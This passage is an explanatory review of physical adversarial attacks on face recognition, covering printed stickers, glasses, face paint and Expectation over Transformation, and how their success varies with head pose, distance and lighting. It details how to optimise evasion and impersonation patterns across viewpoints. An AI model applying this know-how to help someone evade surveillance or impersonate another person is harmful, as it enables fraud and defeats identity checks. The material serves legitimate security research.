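# Adversarial attacks on face recognition across head poses, distances and lighting

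## How face recognition compares faces and what an attack must change

Face recognition software compares a photograph of a face with one or more stored photographs and decides whether they show the same person. People use it to unlock phones, border agencies to check passports, and police forces to search databases. In an adversarial attack, someone tries to make the software decide wrongly by using an image computed for that purpose. The attacker may print the image on a sticker, a mask or a glasses frame, paint it on skin, or project it onto the face as light. Papers call the image a perturbation, a patch or a sticker; this report uses "pattern" for all of these.

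Komkov and Petiushko (2019), in *AdvHat*, attacked ArcFace, a widely used face recognition model, with a printed paper rectangle stuck to the front of a hat. ArcFace scores the similarity of two photographs on a scale that ends at 1. For nine of the ten people photographed from the front in even light, the sticker lowered the score against their own reference photograph to about 0.2 or less, too low for a match at any threshold the paper lists. Four of the ten then wore the same stickers while leaning forward, leaning back and turning left and right, and under three kinds of light. The score stayed under 0.2 with the head leaning forward but climbed as the head came up. Komkov and Petiushko believed that the attack survived rotation as long as the sticker stayed visible, but they called their test set too small for a firm conclusion.

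Later researchers have used more people, more angles and newer models than that experiment did. They are still studying whether a pattern that works from one viewpoint keeps working when the head turns, the camera moves nearer or farther, or the light changes. One position is that a change of viewpoint defeats the pattern, because the camera no longer receives the image that the attacker computed. Another is that a single pattern can work from many viewpoints if its maker optimises it for all of them together. A third is that different viewpoints may need different patterns. To judge between these positions, one has to know how the software processes a face before it reaches a decision.

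### From the camera to the score

A typical system works in five steps. A camera captures an image, a detector finds the face in it, an alignment step brings the face to a standard position and size, a neural network turns the aligned face into a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with a stored one. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026) describes how a surveillance frame of about 2 million pixel values is reduced to five facial landmarks, then to an aligned crop of 12,544 pixels, then to 512 numbers, and finally to one score. *AuraMask* (2026), a paper on protective photo filters, notes that in everyday speech "facial recognition" covers the whole process. A pattern could in principle stop the process early by hiding the face from the detector, but the attacks that matter here allow the face to be detected and aim to change the list of numbers.

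Alignment is the step most directly related to viewpoint. The software locates points such as the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth, then warps the image until those points sit roughly where the network expects them. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) describes the simplest version as a two-dimensional transformation that lines up the eyes and evens out differences in size and rotation. More elaborate methods fit a three-dimensional model and produce a frontal view, which takes more computation. The survey also cites a well-known result that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an older recognition model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of the errors. *CipherFace* (2025), a paper on encrypted face recognition, cites a different estimate that detection contributes up to 42% of a system's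 overall performance and alignment another 6%. This estimate is harder to interpret than the FaceNet comparison because it is unclear what a share of "performance" means.

Alignment can correct some head movements but not others. Yaw is turning the head left or right, pitch is nodding it up or down, and roll is tilting it towards a shoulder. Researchers measure all three in degrees. A flat warp can undo roll by rotating the image. It cannot undo yaw or pitch, because a turned head, for example, hides part of one cheek and foreshortens the rest, and warping cannot restore skin missing from the image. Software can enlarge a distant face to the standard size but cannot recover detail that the camera failed to record. Alignment also does not correct lighting. A pattern on a moving head may therefore reach the network upright and at about the right size, but squeezed, partly hidden, blurred or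 the wrong colour. A viewpoint configuration is one combination of head pose, camera distance and lighting under which a pattern is meant to work.

The list of numbers that the network computes is called an embedding. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) computes a 512-number embedding from each face crop, which measures 112 by 112 pixels and is positioned using five facial points. It rescales every embedding to the same length, so only the direction matters and each face can be pictured as a point on a sphere. During training, the network learns to move embeddings of the same person towards a common centre. ArcFace adds a fixed penalty to the angle between each embedding and its centre, which forces the network to pack each person's embeddings more tightly than it otherwise would. That angle fell from about 90° to about 30° during training.

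The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the embeddings' lengths. Embeddings that point the same way score 1, those at right angles score 0, and those that point in opposite directions score −1. Some papers report a distance instead, where a low value means the faces are alike.

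### The threshold

In verification, the software compares a new photograph with one stored photograph and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. In identification, it compares the new photograph with a gallery of enrolled people and ranks them by cosine similarity, as *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes. If the system may see people who are not enrolled, it also needs a threshold, or it would identify every stranger as someone in the gallery. Komkov and Petiushko's test of their hat sticker suggests that an attack can put the wrong person at the top of the ranking. They compared the wearers with 1,000 people from a public database, and in almost every case the closest of those people scored higher than the wearer's own photograph, although the sticker was not designed to do this.

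Raising the threshold lowers the false accept rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, but it also makes the system reject more people who are who they claim to be. *A Tale of Two Errors*, an explainer from the US standards institute NIST, suggests that a good trade-off for a phone is to let a stranger in once in 10,000 attempts and lock the owner out once in 100,000. A busy airport or a police search needs a different setting because the phone's error rate would cause many disruptions a day.

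The match thresholds in use vary widely. *City Sentinel* (2026) describes a surveillance system built on ArcFace embeddings that treats any score above 0.35 as a match. *Drishti AI-Event Guardian* (2026), a crowd-monitoring system that looks for missing people and also uses ArcFace, sets the threshold at 0.72, which its designers chose using only 200 test pairs. *Detection of Face Recognition Adversarial Attacks* (2019) uses 0.448, the point at which false accepts and false rejects were equally common. Komkov and Petiushko report that ArcFace's threshold on one standard identification test rises from 0.328 to 0.823 as the permitted false accept rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000.

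### Evasion and impersonation

An attacker may aim for one of two errors. In evasion, the system fails to match a person to their own enrolled image. Many papers call this dodging, and Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation. In impersonation, the system matches a person to a specific other identity chosen by the attacker.

An example with invented numbers shows both. Suppose embeddings have two numbers instead of 512. Anna's enrolled photograph has the embedding (1, 0), Ben's has (0, 1), and the threshold is 0.5. Anna steps in front of the camera once without a pattern and twice with one.

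| What the camera sees | Embedding | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, no pattern | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 0.28 | Match with Anna |
| Anna, evasion pattern | (0.28, −0.96) | 0.28 | −0.96 | No match |
| Anna, impersonation pattern | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.28 | 0.96 | Match with Ben |

The evasion pattern only has to move the embedding away from Anna's, in any direction, while the impersonation pattern has to bring it close to Ben's. This is one reason researchers generally find impersonation harder. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zheng, Fan and colleagues, 2021) defines evasion as minimising the similarity between two photographs of the same person, and impersonation as maximising the similarity between photographs of two different people.

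### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

To find such a pattern, the attacker usually starts from an arbitrary image and changes it in small steps, each in a direction that moves the score toward the attacker's goal. With white-box access, meaning knowledge of the model's internals, the attacker can calculate that direction exactly. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit photographs and observe the answers. Attackers commonly get around this limit by making the pattern on a model they do have and hoping it also works on the target, which researchers call transfer.

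An attack made against one model can transfer poorly to others. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) computed striped and chevron face paint patterns meant to stop recognition. In simulation, the best stripes made against one FaceNet model cut that model's recognition accuracy to 0.1%. The same stripes left another convolutional model with 70.8% accuracy and a transformer, a newer type of network, with 73.6%. A success rate therefore means little without knowing which model the pattern was made against and which model it was tested on.

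What the attacker can touch matters just as much. Somebody who can edit the image file may alter any pixel by any amount, including the background, and the network receives exactly what the editor saved. Somebody who stands in front of a camera can change only what the camera sees. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, write the second case as

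x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · p

where x is the ordinary photograph, p is the pattern, and M is a mask with the value 1 where the pattern sits and 0 everywhere else. The formula describes the attacker's plan. In practice the pattern has to pass from a file to paper, paint or light, and then back through a lens into another file, and it loses something both times. The printer or projector shifts its colours on the way out, and on the way back the angle, the distance, the lighting and the camera's resolution all leave their mark.

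Most people who would want to use or prevent such attacks care about this physical case. Zheng and colleagues note that attackers usually cannot access the digital input of a working system. Borsukiewicz and colleagues similarly note that the privacy filters people apply to their own pictures do not protect them in photographs that strangers take in the street.

Attacks are much less effective on real faces than on image files. *Robust Attacks on Deep Learning Face Recognition in the Physical World* (2020) tested stickers in 600 digital and 3,300 physical impersonation trials against each target system, and the success rate fell by half on average from the digital trials to the physical ones. An older method based on spectacle frames worked on image files but failed on real faces. In the same tests, attackers who faced the camera directly could hardly fool ArcFace, so the frontal view is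 not always the best one for an attacker. The gap between digital and physical results has not closed since then. Borsukiewicz and colleagues took 1,120 photographs of 20 people wearing the team's face paint and found that their simulation had overestimated the effect, although it mostly ranked the patterns and the models in the right order.

### Two ways to measure success

Most papers report an attack success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023) counts an impersonation as a success if the score reaches the threshold and an evasion as a success if the score falls below it. The threshold is set so that 0.1% of comparisons between different people pass. An "attempt" may be a whole trial or a single video frame. The difference matters because a system that acts on any one matching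 frame will still catch a wearer who evades it in 90% of frames.

The success rate also depends on the threshold, since a stricter one makes it harder to impersonate someone else but easier to avoid being recognized. For that reason, Komkov and Petiushko did not give a percentage of successful evasions. Zheng and colleagues likewise reported the mean cosine similarity between the photographs with the pattern and the reference photograph. That measure does not depend on the threshold, but it does not show whether the system declared a match.

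Their own results show that average similarity alone is not enough to tell how many attacks succeed. Forehead stickers on ten people lowered the average similarity to the wearer's own photograph from 0.92 to 0.31, and other stickers raised the average similarity to a chosen victim from 0.09 to 0.30. Each person's individual average covers about 35 video frames. If we apply the thresholds of the two surveillance systems above to these individual averages, nine of the ten people evade recognition at 0.35 and three pass for their victim, with a fourth at the threshold. At 0.72, all ten evade recognition and none passes for their victim. This is only an illustration, since the thresholds belong to other systems, but only the threshold differs between the two counts.

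A turned head makes it harder to measure how well a pattern works. Suppose Anna turns while wearing her evasion pattern, and her embedding moves to (0.6, −0.8). Her similarity to her own photograph is now 0.6, so the system recognises her and the attack counts as a failure, although the score is still well below the 0.96 of her bare face. The opposite mistake is easier to overlook. A large yaw lowers the score even without a pattern, so an evasion rate measured at that angle may overstate the pattern's effect. Komkov and Petiushko guarded against this by photographing each wearer twice in every condition, once in the plain hat and once with the sticker on it, and comparing the two scores.

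## The case that a change of viewpoint defeats the pattern

The sceptical position took shape in 2017, in an argument about stop signs. Other researchers had shown that a printed adversarial image could fool a neural network through a camera, but they had usually taken a single photograph from close up. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, objected that a car's camera views a sign from many distances and angles as the car approaches, and that a pattern computed for one of those views would fail in most of the others. The models they tested are long out of date, but their reasoning still matters for face recognition because a head also moves in front of a camera.

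### The stop-sign experiments

The team photographed 180 stop signs from a car and used 100 of the pictures to attack YOLO, an object detector (software that finds and labels objects in a picture). They cropped each picture to the sign, made an adversarial version with each of three standard methods, printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. A sheet of A4 is much smaller than a real sign, so these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. From 0.5 metres, the most effective method cut detection from 65% of the unaltered prints to 29%. From 1.5 metres, YOLO detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the pattern had almost no effect. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because YOLO already missed nearly three quarters of the unaltered prints at that distance.

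By contrast, a pattern that the team had computed against a road-sign classifier worked better from farther away. The detector found 47% of prints with this pattern at 0.5 metres and 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of unaltered prints. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern's coarser texture. They concluded that each pattern works best at a particular distance and loses its effect at others.

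Lu and colleagues also fixed large prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen recording two frames a second. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and labelled it correctly in the rest, and they suspected that those two mistakes were ordinary errors. Their evidence on angle was thin. With the camera about 20 centimetres from an altered sign, the detector took it for a toilet from one angle and for a stop sign from all the others. They called this a simple experiment and left a proper test of angle to later work.

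They argued that a car could take a majority vote over successive frames and so ignore the occasional mistake. This works because the attacker can't control how the car approaches. A surveillance camera that films a passer-by has the same advantage, but someone at a door camera can hold still at the one angle where the pattern works.

Later that year, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) reported an apparent counterexample in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. With black and white stickers on a stop sign, they made a classifier read it as a different sign in 100% of their laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran YOLO and a second detector, Faster R-CNN, on the other team's pictures and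 videos. Both detectors found every altered sign in the pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. Lu, Sibai and colleagues gave no detection rates because they considered the effect too strong to need significance testing.

They attributed the disagreement to cropping. Eykholt and colleagues had cropped each image to the sign and resized it before classification, which removes much of the effect of distance and slant. A detector has to find the sign and never frames it exactly, so the pattern's position and size vary. For faces, this argument partly favours the attacker, because alignment does roughly what cropping did for the sign, although it cannot undo yaw or pitch.

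Lu and colleagues also had a more general reason for doubt. A network that is accurate on ordinary photographs must misclassify very few of its likely inputs. A pattern that works across two angles and a range of distances needs a continuous family of wrongly labelled images, one for every position of the camera. It is unclear why a network's errors would line up with the camera's movements. One possible answer is that training on many views of an object teaches the network to treat those views alike, even when it is wrong about them. Lu and colleagues thought this possible but unproven. Their argument makes a pattern that works from many viewpoints surprising without ruling it out, and they said they were not claiming that detectors were immune.

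### What the camera loses

The simplest loss is foreshortening. When a flat pattern turns away from the camera by an angle t, its apparent width shrinks to cos t of its full width, which is 0.94 at 20 degrees, 0.71 at 45 and 0.50 at 60. The first few degrees remove almost no width, and each further degree removes more than the last. On a head, the loss also depends on where the pattern sits. The table compares a pattern in the middle of the forehead with one on the side, which already faces 40 degrees away when the wearer looks into the camera.

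| Position of the head | Visible width, middle of forehead | Visible width, side of forehead |
|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| Turned 20° so that the side pattern moves away | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| Turned 20° the other way | 0.94 | 0.94 |

The same turn narrows the middle pattern by 6% and the side pattern by about a third, while a turn in the opposite direction makes the side pattern wider than before. The effect of a 20-degree yaw therefore depends on the direction of the turn and the position of the pattern. Pitch reduces a pattern's height in the same way. These figures assume that the pattern is small enough to treat as flat and that the camera is far enough away for its lines of sight to be nearly parallel. They describe only what reaches the camera, and a network may still respond to a pattern at half its width or stop responding after a much smaller change.

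Parts of the head can also hide the pattern. If the wearer in the table turns 50 degrees in the unfavourable direction, the side pattern is edge-on and has no visible width. Beyond that angle, the head blocks it. The nose, brow or hair may cover other patterns at much smaller angles. The stop-sign experiments could not show this, because a flat sign has nothing in front of it. This is the sceptics' strongest argument, since no method of computing a pattern helps if the camera cannot see it.

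Fine detail disappears earlier because, as a pattern shrinks in the image, each pixel averages a larger piece of it, and thin black and white stripes merge into grey. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, point out that this happens when the camera moves away, when it views the pattern at a slant, or when software resizes the picture. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, took ten images in which small alterations hid a stop sign from a detector, halved the resolution and enlarged the images again. The detector then found all ten signs. A much coarser pattern, which they computed from many video frames, still worked after the same treatment. The detector found that sign in 1 of 110 frames before resizing and in 8 afterwards.

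Printed patterns also generally weaken as the viewpoint changes. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), the average precision (a standard accuracy score) of a detector under attack rose from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 metres. Bagley and colleagues displayed patterns on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard figures and tested them at 2 to 9 metres and up to 45 degrees to either side. The effect tended to shrink with distance and angle, but irregularly, and some patterns kept working at extreme angles.

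Colour is a different kind of loss. To keep their patterns to colours that a printer can reproduce, Eykholt and colleagues added a penalty called the non-printability score, which they based on earlier work on adversarial glasses:

NPS = Σ (over colours c in the pattern) Π (over printable colours q) |c − q|

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together that colour's distances from all the printable colours, so the product is zero if the colour is itself printable. The printing error is the same from every viewpoint, so it cannot explain why a pattern works from the front and fails from the side. It can only weaken the pattern from the start, so that a smaller turn defeats it. Colour shifts caused by the light do change as the wearer moves.

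### A measurement from 2026

*AngleRoCL* (2025) still describes most stop-sign patterns as effective only at fixed angles or over a narrow range of angles. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) set out to map that range. They photograph a real scene from many positions and turn the photographs into a three-dimensional model made of small coloured blobs, which software can render from new camera positions. They compute a pattern for one view, attach it to the surface of an object in the model, and leave it unchanged while the virtual camera moves. The set of conditions under which the pattern still works is its "operational envelope".

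To check the renderings, the researchers also printed patterns and stuck them on objects in seven real scenes, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. The patterns were meant to make an image classifier give a label the attacker chose. The table shows the share of real photographs in which the classifier gave that label.

| Distance | Angle under 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
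| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | not reported |

The sceptics would predict the results in the top row but not those in the middle row (1 to 3 metres), where the patterns did best at the steepest angles. Yuan and Zhang do not explain this, and with only seven scenes, a few unusual objects could be responsible. Whatever the cause, the cosine of the angle does not predict the success rate.

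Overall, the printed patterns succeeded in 45.3% of photographs and the rendered ones in 46.0% of matching views. These figures are close partly because errors cancel out. Beyond 3 metres and at angles under 15 degrees, the renderings predicted 42.2% success but the printed patterns achieved 24.7%, so Yuan and Zhang rely on the shorter distances. A common shortcut, warping a flat pattern and pasting it into the picture, was far less accurate at close range and steep angles, where it predicted 59.9% success and the printed patterns achieved 0.2%. A claim that a pattern survives large angles may therefore depend on whether the test used a real surface or a pasted image.

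The main experiment covered 59 scenes of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, each rendered from 2,457 views. Attacks that aimed at a chosen label succeeded most often near the view for which Yuan and Zhang had computed the pattern, and their success fell sharply as the yaw, pitch or distance changed. Roll mattered less. Larger patterns succeeded more often but failed at the same views. In the driving scenes, success fell unevenly on either side of the original view. That view already showed the roadside sign at an angle, so moving the camera one way exposed more of the sign and the other way less, as with the pattern on the side of the forehead.

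Yuan and Zhang computed these patterns with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many sampled viewing conditions and is the usual reply to the sceptics. Their standard settings included rotations of up to 20 degrees within the image and changes of size from 0.7 to 1.25 times. Without EOT, the patterns had almost no effect away from the original view. EOT widened the working range considerably, but settings wider than the standard ones brought no consistent further gain. However, all these transformations distorted flat images from a single view. The experiment did not include patterns computed from several real viewpoints, which would be a harder test of the sceptics' claim.

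Yuan and Zhang tested three image classifiers and two object detectors on rigid objects, not faces, and did not vary the lighting. None of these models compares embeddings against a threshold, as face recognition systems do, so the percentages cannot be applied to face recognition.

### What the position has to concede

The failure of patterns made for one view does not show that patterns made for many views fail. In the first stop-sign paper, Lu and colleagues computed every pattern from a single picture. Eykholt and colleagues made the signs used in the second paper with a method that samples many distances and angles, but they designed them to fool classifiers, and the sceptics tested them on detectors. The signs may have failed because the pattern did not transfer to another kind of model, regardless of viewpoint.

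In December 2017, three of the four sceptics, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, reported a counterexample. They computed patterns from many video frames at once and tested them on frames from other videos. In one experiment, they digitally altered frames to hide a face from a face detector, though they did not test a recognition model. Small alterations hid the face in all 60 frames used to compute them, but the detector still found it in 16 of 20 new frames. With large alterations, it found the face in only 1 of the 20. This is good evidence that a pattern can carry over to new viewpoints, though it comes from a single still face.

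Printed signs gave a more mixed result. The detector found the brighter print of their most heavily altered sign in 1 of 35 frames against a background of trees, but in 22 of 24 frames close up against the sky. Other attacks soon worked better. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) reports posters and stickers that made a detector ignore a stop sign at varying distances and perspectives. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) describes a pattern that hides a pedestrian best from straight ahead but still works acceptably, in its authors' judgement, at 30 degrees to either side.

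Sceptics can still argue that a pattern must be large and obvious to work from many viewpoints. The alterations that worked across views in 2017 were, and when Lu, Sibai and Fabry confined them to one region of the face, the detector still found the face. But that was a test of detection, not recognition. A sticker can leave a face easy to detect and still change its embedding, as Komkov and Petiushko's hat sticker did.

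## The case that one pattern can be optimised for many viewpoints

The patterns in the first stop-sign experiments mostly failed from new positions, but Lu and colleagues had computed each one from a single photograph. An attacker who expects the head to turn can instead choose a set of viewpoints, work out how the pattern would look from each, and adjust it until it does well across the whole set. The result is still a single image that can be printed or projected. Its success depends heavily on which viewpoints are in the set and how the computation weights them.

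### Choosing the viewpoints

The oldest approach is to photograph the attacker many times. For *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues took 30 to 50 photographs of each of three wearers, who kept a neutral expression and moved their heads slightly between shots. The team then searched for one colouring of the spectacle frames that would mislead the network on all the photographs. They did this by reducing the total loss across the set, where loss is a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. At each step they also shifted and tilted the frames slightly at random, because glasses don't sit in exactly the same place each time they are worn.

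The team then took new photographs of the wearers in the printed frames and tested them on two networks, one trained to recognise 10 people and the other 143. Evasion worked in 80% to 100% of the photographs, depending on the wearer and the network. Impersonation was far less consistent, with four of the six attacks succeeding in about 88% or more of the photographs and the other two in about 16%. When the team accepted only high-confidence matches, the success rate of those two attacks fell to zero.

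These results are out of date. Both networks picked a name from a short list instead of comparing embeddings, and Zheng and colleagues note that the method does not fool newer models such as ArcFace. The test photographs were new, but they did not cover a new range of viewpoints. The wearers stood at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows, and Sharif and colleagues acknowledged that a surveillance camera in the street would be harder to fool. Every physical trial used a pattern made from the full set of photographs, so we can't tell from them how much the extra photographs helped.

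The same team widened the set in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives* (2019) and claimed that the resulting spectacle frames were more robust than earlier ones. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, the team collected photographs in a wide range of poses and improved on an earlier method by 45%. The survey gives the range of head positions as about 17 degrees of yaw, 13 of pitch and 4 of roll, which is well beyond a slight movement but far from a profile view.

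Collecting photographs is slow, so later researchers generated the variation by computer. At each step of the optimisation, the software applies a new random rotation, size, position and brightness to a single picture. This is quick, but the attacker gets only the kinds of variation that the software can produce. Rotating a flat picture imitates roll, which alignment removes anyway. Imitating yaw and pitch properly requires a three-dimensional model of the head.

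Zheng and colleagues developed PadvFace, a method for making forehead stickers that uses photographs with random changes applied. They took one frame from each of four videos of the wearer, who sat still with a happy, sad, neutral or open-mouthed expression. They then rotated the faces by up to 3 degrees within the image, changed their size by up to 6%, varied the brightness and contrast, and bent and turned the sticker very slightly. The resulting images therefore covered expression and light well but included almost no head turns.

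The remaining option is an explicit list of camera positions. The list shows which viewpoints the pattern is meant to cover, but it grows quickly. Seven yaw angles, five pitch angles, three distances and three kinds of light make 315 combinations. Random sampling reduces the work by using only a few combinations at each step, but some may rarely come up.

### Expectation over Transformation and the turtle

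In the summer of 2017, the same season as the first stop-sign paper, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced EOT. They cited the sceptics' results as evidence that standard methods fail when the camera moves, and proposed to optimise over the movement itself:

maximise over x′:  E over t from T [ log P(y | t(x′)) − c · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original picture or surface colouring and x′ is the altered one. T is the chosen set of viewing conditions, t is one condition drawn from it at random, and t(x′) is what the network would receive under that condition. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the network assigns to y, the wrong label the attacker wants. The function d measures how different x′ looks from x, and c sets how heavily that difference counts. E is the average over the conditions in T. The attacker looks for the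 alteration that produces the highest average confidence in the wrong label without changing the appearance too much. In an attack on face recognition, a similarity score replaces the log probability.

No computer can average over every possible condition, so Athalye and colleagues estimated the average from a small random batch of conditions at each step. They adjusted the colours slightly to raise that average, then replaced part of the batch with new conditions. A change that helps from one angle but hurts equally from another cancels out, so the pattern accumulates changes that help from most angles.

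The first experiment used flat pictures, rotated by up to 22.5 degrees and resized. Across 1,000 pictures, the network gave the chosen wrong label under 96.4% of the random conditions. For solid objects, the method treated rendering a three-dimensional model as one more transformation. With the position and light fixed, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of colours on the object's surface, so software can calculate which points to recolour. Ten models with 20 target labels each gave 200 altered objects, which produced the chosen label in 83.4% of random views on average, though some did much worse.

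They then 3D-printed a turtle they wanted the network to label a rifle, and a baseball they wanted it to label an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each while walking around it and moving it up and down.

| Object | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so its ordinary errors can't explain these results. The turtle is direct evidence against the claim that a change of viewpoint defeats the pattern. It also bears on the sceptics' question of why a network's mistakes should persist as the camera moves. When the network didn't classify the turtle as a rifle, it most often classified it as a revolver or a holster. These related mistakes fit an explanation Lu and colleagues had thought possible, that a network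 learns to treat many views of an object alike, but they don't prove it.

A turtle is an easier case than a face, however, because the pattern covers its whole body. Cameras in front of and behind the turtle see different parts of the pattern, so the optimisation can use different areas of a single pattern for different views. A sticker in the middle of the forehead has no other surface to use, and the camera can no longer see it once the head turns far enough.

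*Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a camouflage pattern for objects, meant to fool object detectors from all directions. While optimising the pattern, the researchers repeatedly remove parts of the visible information so that its effect does not depend on any one part. They report that it fools detectors consistently over a wide range of camera directions and distances, and illustrate this with selected photographs. The same method could help a face pattern work when hair or the nose partly covers it.

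The turtle also provides little evidence about distance. The camera's distance varied only from 2.5 to 3 units in the computation, a factor of 1.2, while the object could turn to any angle. The network was an image classifier, now long out of date, so the experiment left open the sceptics' separate objection that detectors are harder to fool.

Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs a larger alteration to work under a wider range of conditions. For example, a pattern that must survive rotation, shifting and resizing needs more visible change than one that must survive only rotation of up to 30 degrees. If the range is too wide, no pattern will work across all of it. This supports the sceptics' complaint that patterns for many viewpoints tend to be conspicuous, although that matters less when the attacker wears a large printed sticker, which is conspicuous anyway.

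### Average, worst case and curriculum

EOT gives every condition equal weight, but there are alternatives. Suppose Anna wants to pass for Ben in three head positions. Zheng and colleagues define the impersonation loss as L = (1 − cosine similarity to the victim) / 2, so a lower loss means a closer match. Anna's current pattern gives similarities of 0.6 facing the camera, 0.4 with a small turn and −0.2 with a larger one. The losses are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. If the similarity threshold is 0.35, she passes for Ben in the first two positions and fails in the third.

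The average loss across the three positions is 0.37, and the worst is 0.6, at the larger turn. An attacker who minimises the average gives each position a third of the weight, while one who minimises the worst case works only on reducing the loss at the larger turn until another position's loss is the highest.

These two rules can select different patterns. If pattern A has losses of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.8, and pattern B has a loss of 0.32 in every position, the averaging rule selects A because its average is slightly lower, at 0.317. But A fails at the larger turn, while B gives a similarity of 0.36 everywhere and gets Anna past the threshold all three times. A has the lower average because its other two matches are closer than the system requires.

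*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) develops the worst-case approach. Its method adjusts the weight of each transformation during the computation, and EOT is the special case in which all the weights stay equal. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, adjusting the weights raised the success rate for the transformations as a group by an average of 9.39% over EOT. This supports the principle, but the test was digital and used everyday objects, not printed patterns on faces.

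Worst-case weighting can also stall if one head position hides the pattern completely. Changing the pattern's colours does not affect the loss at that position, so it may remain the worst and leave the computation with nothing to improve. An average is safer here because the hidden position only adds a constant, and the other positions can still improve.

PadvFace uses a curriculum, which starts with the easy conditions and brings in the hard ones later. Zheng and colleagues argue that trying to satisfy every condition from the start can leave the computation stuck at a poor solution. They give each condition i a weight pᵢ between 0 and 1, and choose the weight that minimises

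pᵢLᵢ + λ(½pᵢ² − pᵢ)

where Lᵢ is the loss under that condition and λ controls how difficult a condition may be before the method ignores it. The minimum lies where the slope, Lᵢ + λpᵢ − λ, equals zero. This gives

pᵢ = 1 − Lᵢ/λ

with any negative result set to 0. The program calculates the weights, improves the pattern using them, and then calculates the weights again from the new losses. It raises λ in stages. The table compares the weights in Anna's case.

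| Method | Facing the camera, loss 0.2 | Small turn, loss 0.3 | Larger turn, loss 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Worst case | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Curriculum, λ = 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Curriculum, λ = 1 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

At λ = 0.5, the method gives no weight to the larger turn. Even at λ = 1, it gives that turn only half the weight of the frontal view. The curriculum therefore gives more weight to the easy conditions, unlike the worst-case rule, which prioritises the hardest.

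As λ grows, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes a plain average again. Zheng and colleagues set the mean weight to 1 for their final stage, so every condition counts fully. The curriculum therefore changes how the optimisation reaches a solution, but the final objective is the same as in EOT. They compared the two methods for one wearer on 400 simulated conditions. The curriculum made slower progress at first but ended with a lower loss. One wearer is weak evidence, and because the conditions included hardly any yaw or pitch, the comparison can't show whether a curriculum helps with turned heads.

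The best rule for an attacker depends on the camera. Someone who can hold one pose at a door can mostly ignore the difficult positions, but someone who has to evade a surveillance camera in every frame should care most about the worst position.

### What an average can hide

The same problem affects how researchers report results. If a pattern succeeds in 80% of photographs split equally among five head poses, it may work four times out of five in every pose, or every time in four poses and never in the fifth.

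The two cases have the same 80% success rate but very different results for evasion. A passer-by might go through all five poses while the system takes one frame in each, with a single match enough to identify them. In the second case, the system always identifies them. In the first, they escape with a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%, if successes in different frames are independent. Neighbouring video frames look much alike, so assuming independence can overstate or understate the chance of escape, depending on the setting.

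To tell these cases apart, a study has to report success separately for each pose and test the pattern from held-out viewpoints, which weren't used to make it. Otherwise, the study may miss that the pattern works from a few particular viewpoints but fails between them. The difficulty of the test depends on where the held-out viewpoints lie. In their simulations, Athalye and colleagues drew new random views from the same range they had used to make the objects, and they warned that EOT gives no guarantee outside that range. Similarly, if a pattern made for yaws between −20 and 20 degrees succeeds at a held-out yaw of 13 degrees, that is fair evidence that it works between the angles used to make it, but not that it works at 40 degrees.

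### Eighteen viewpoints and twenty new ones

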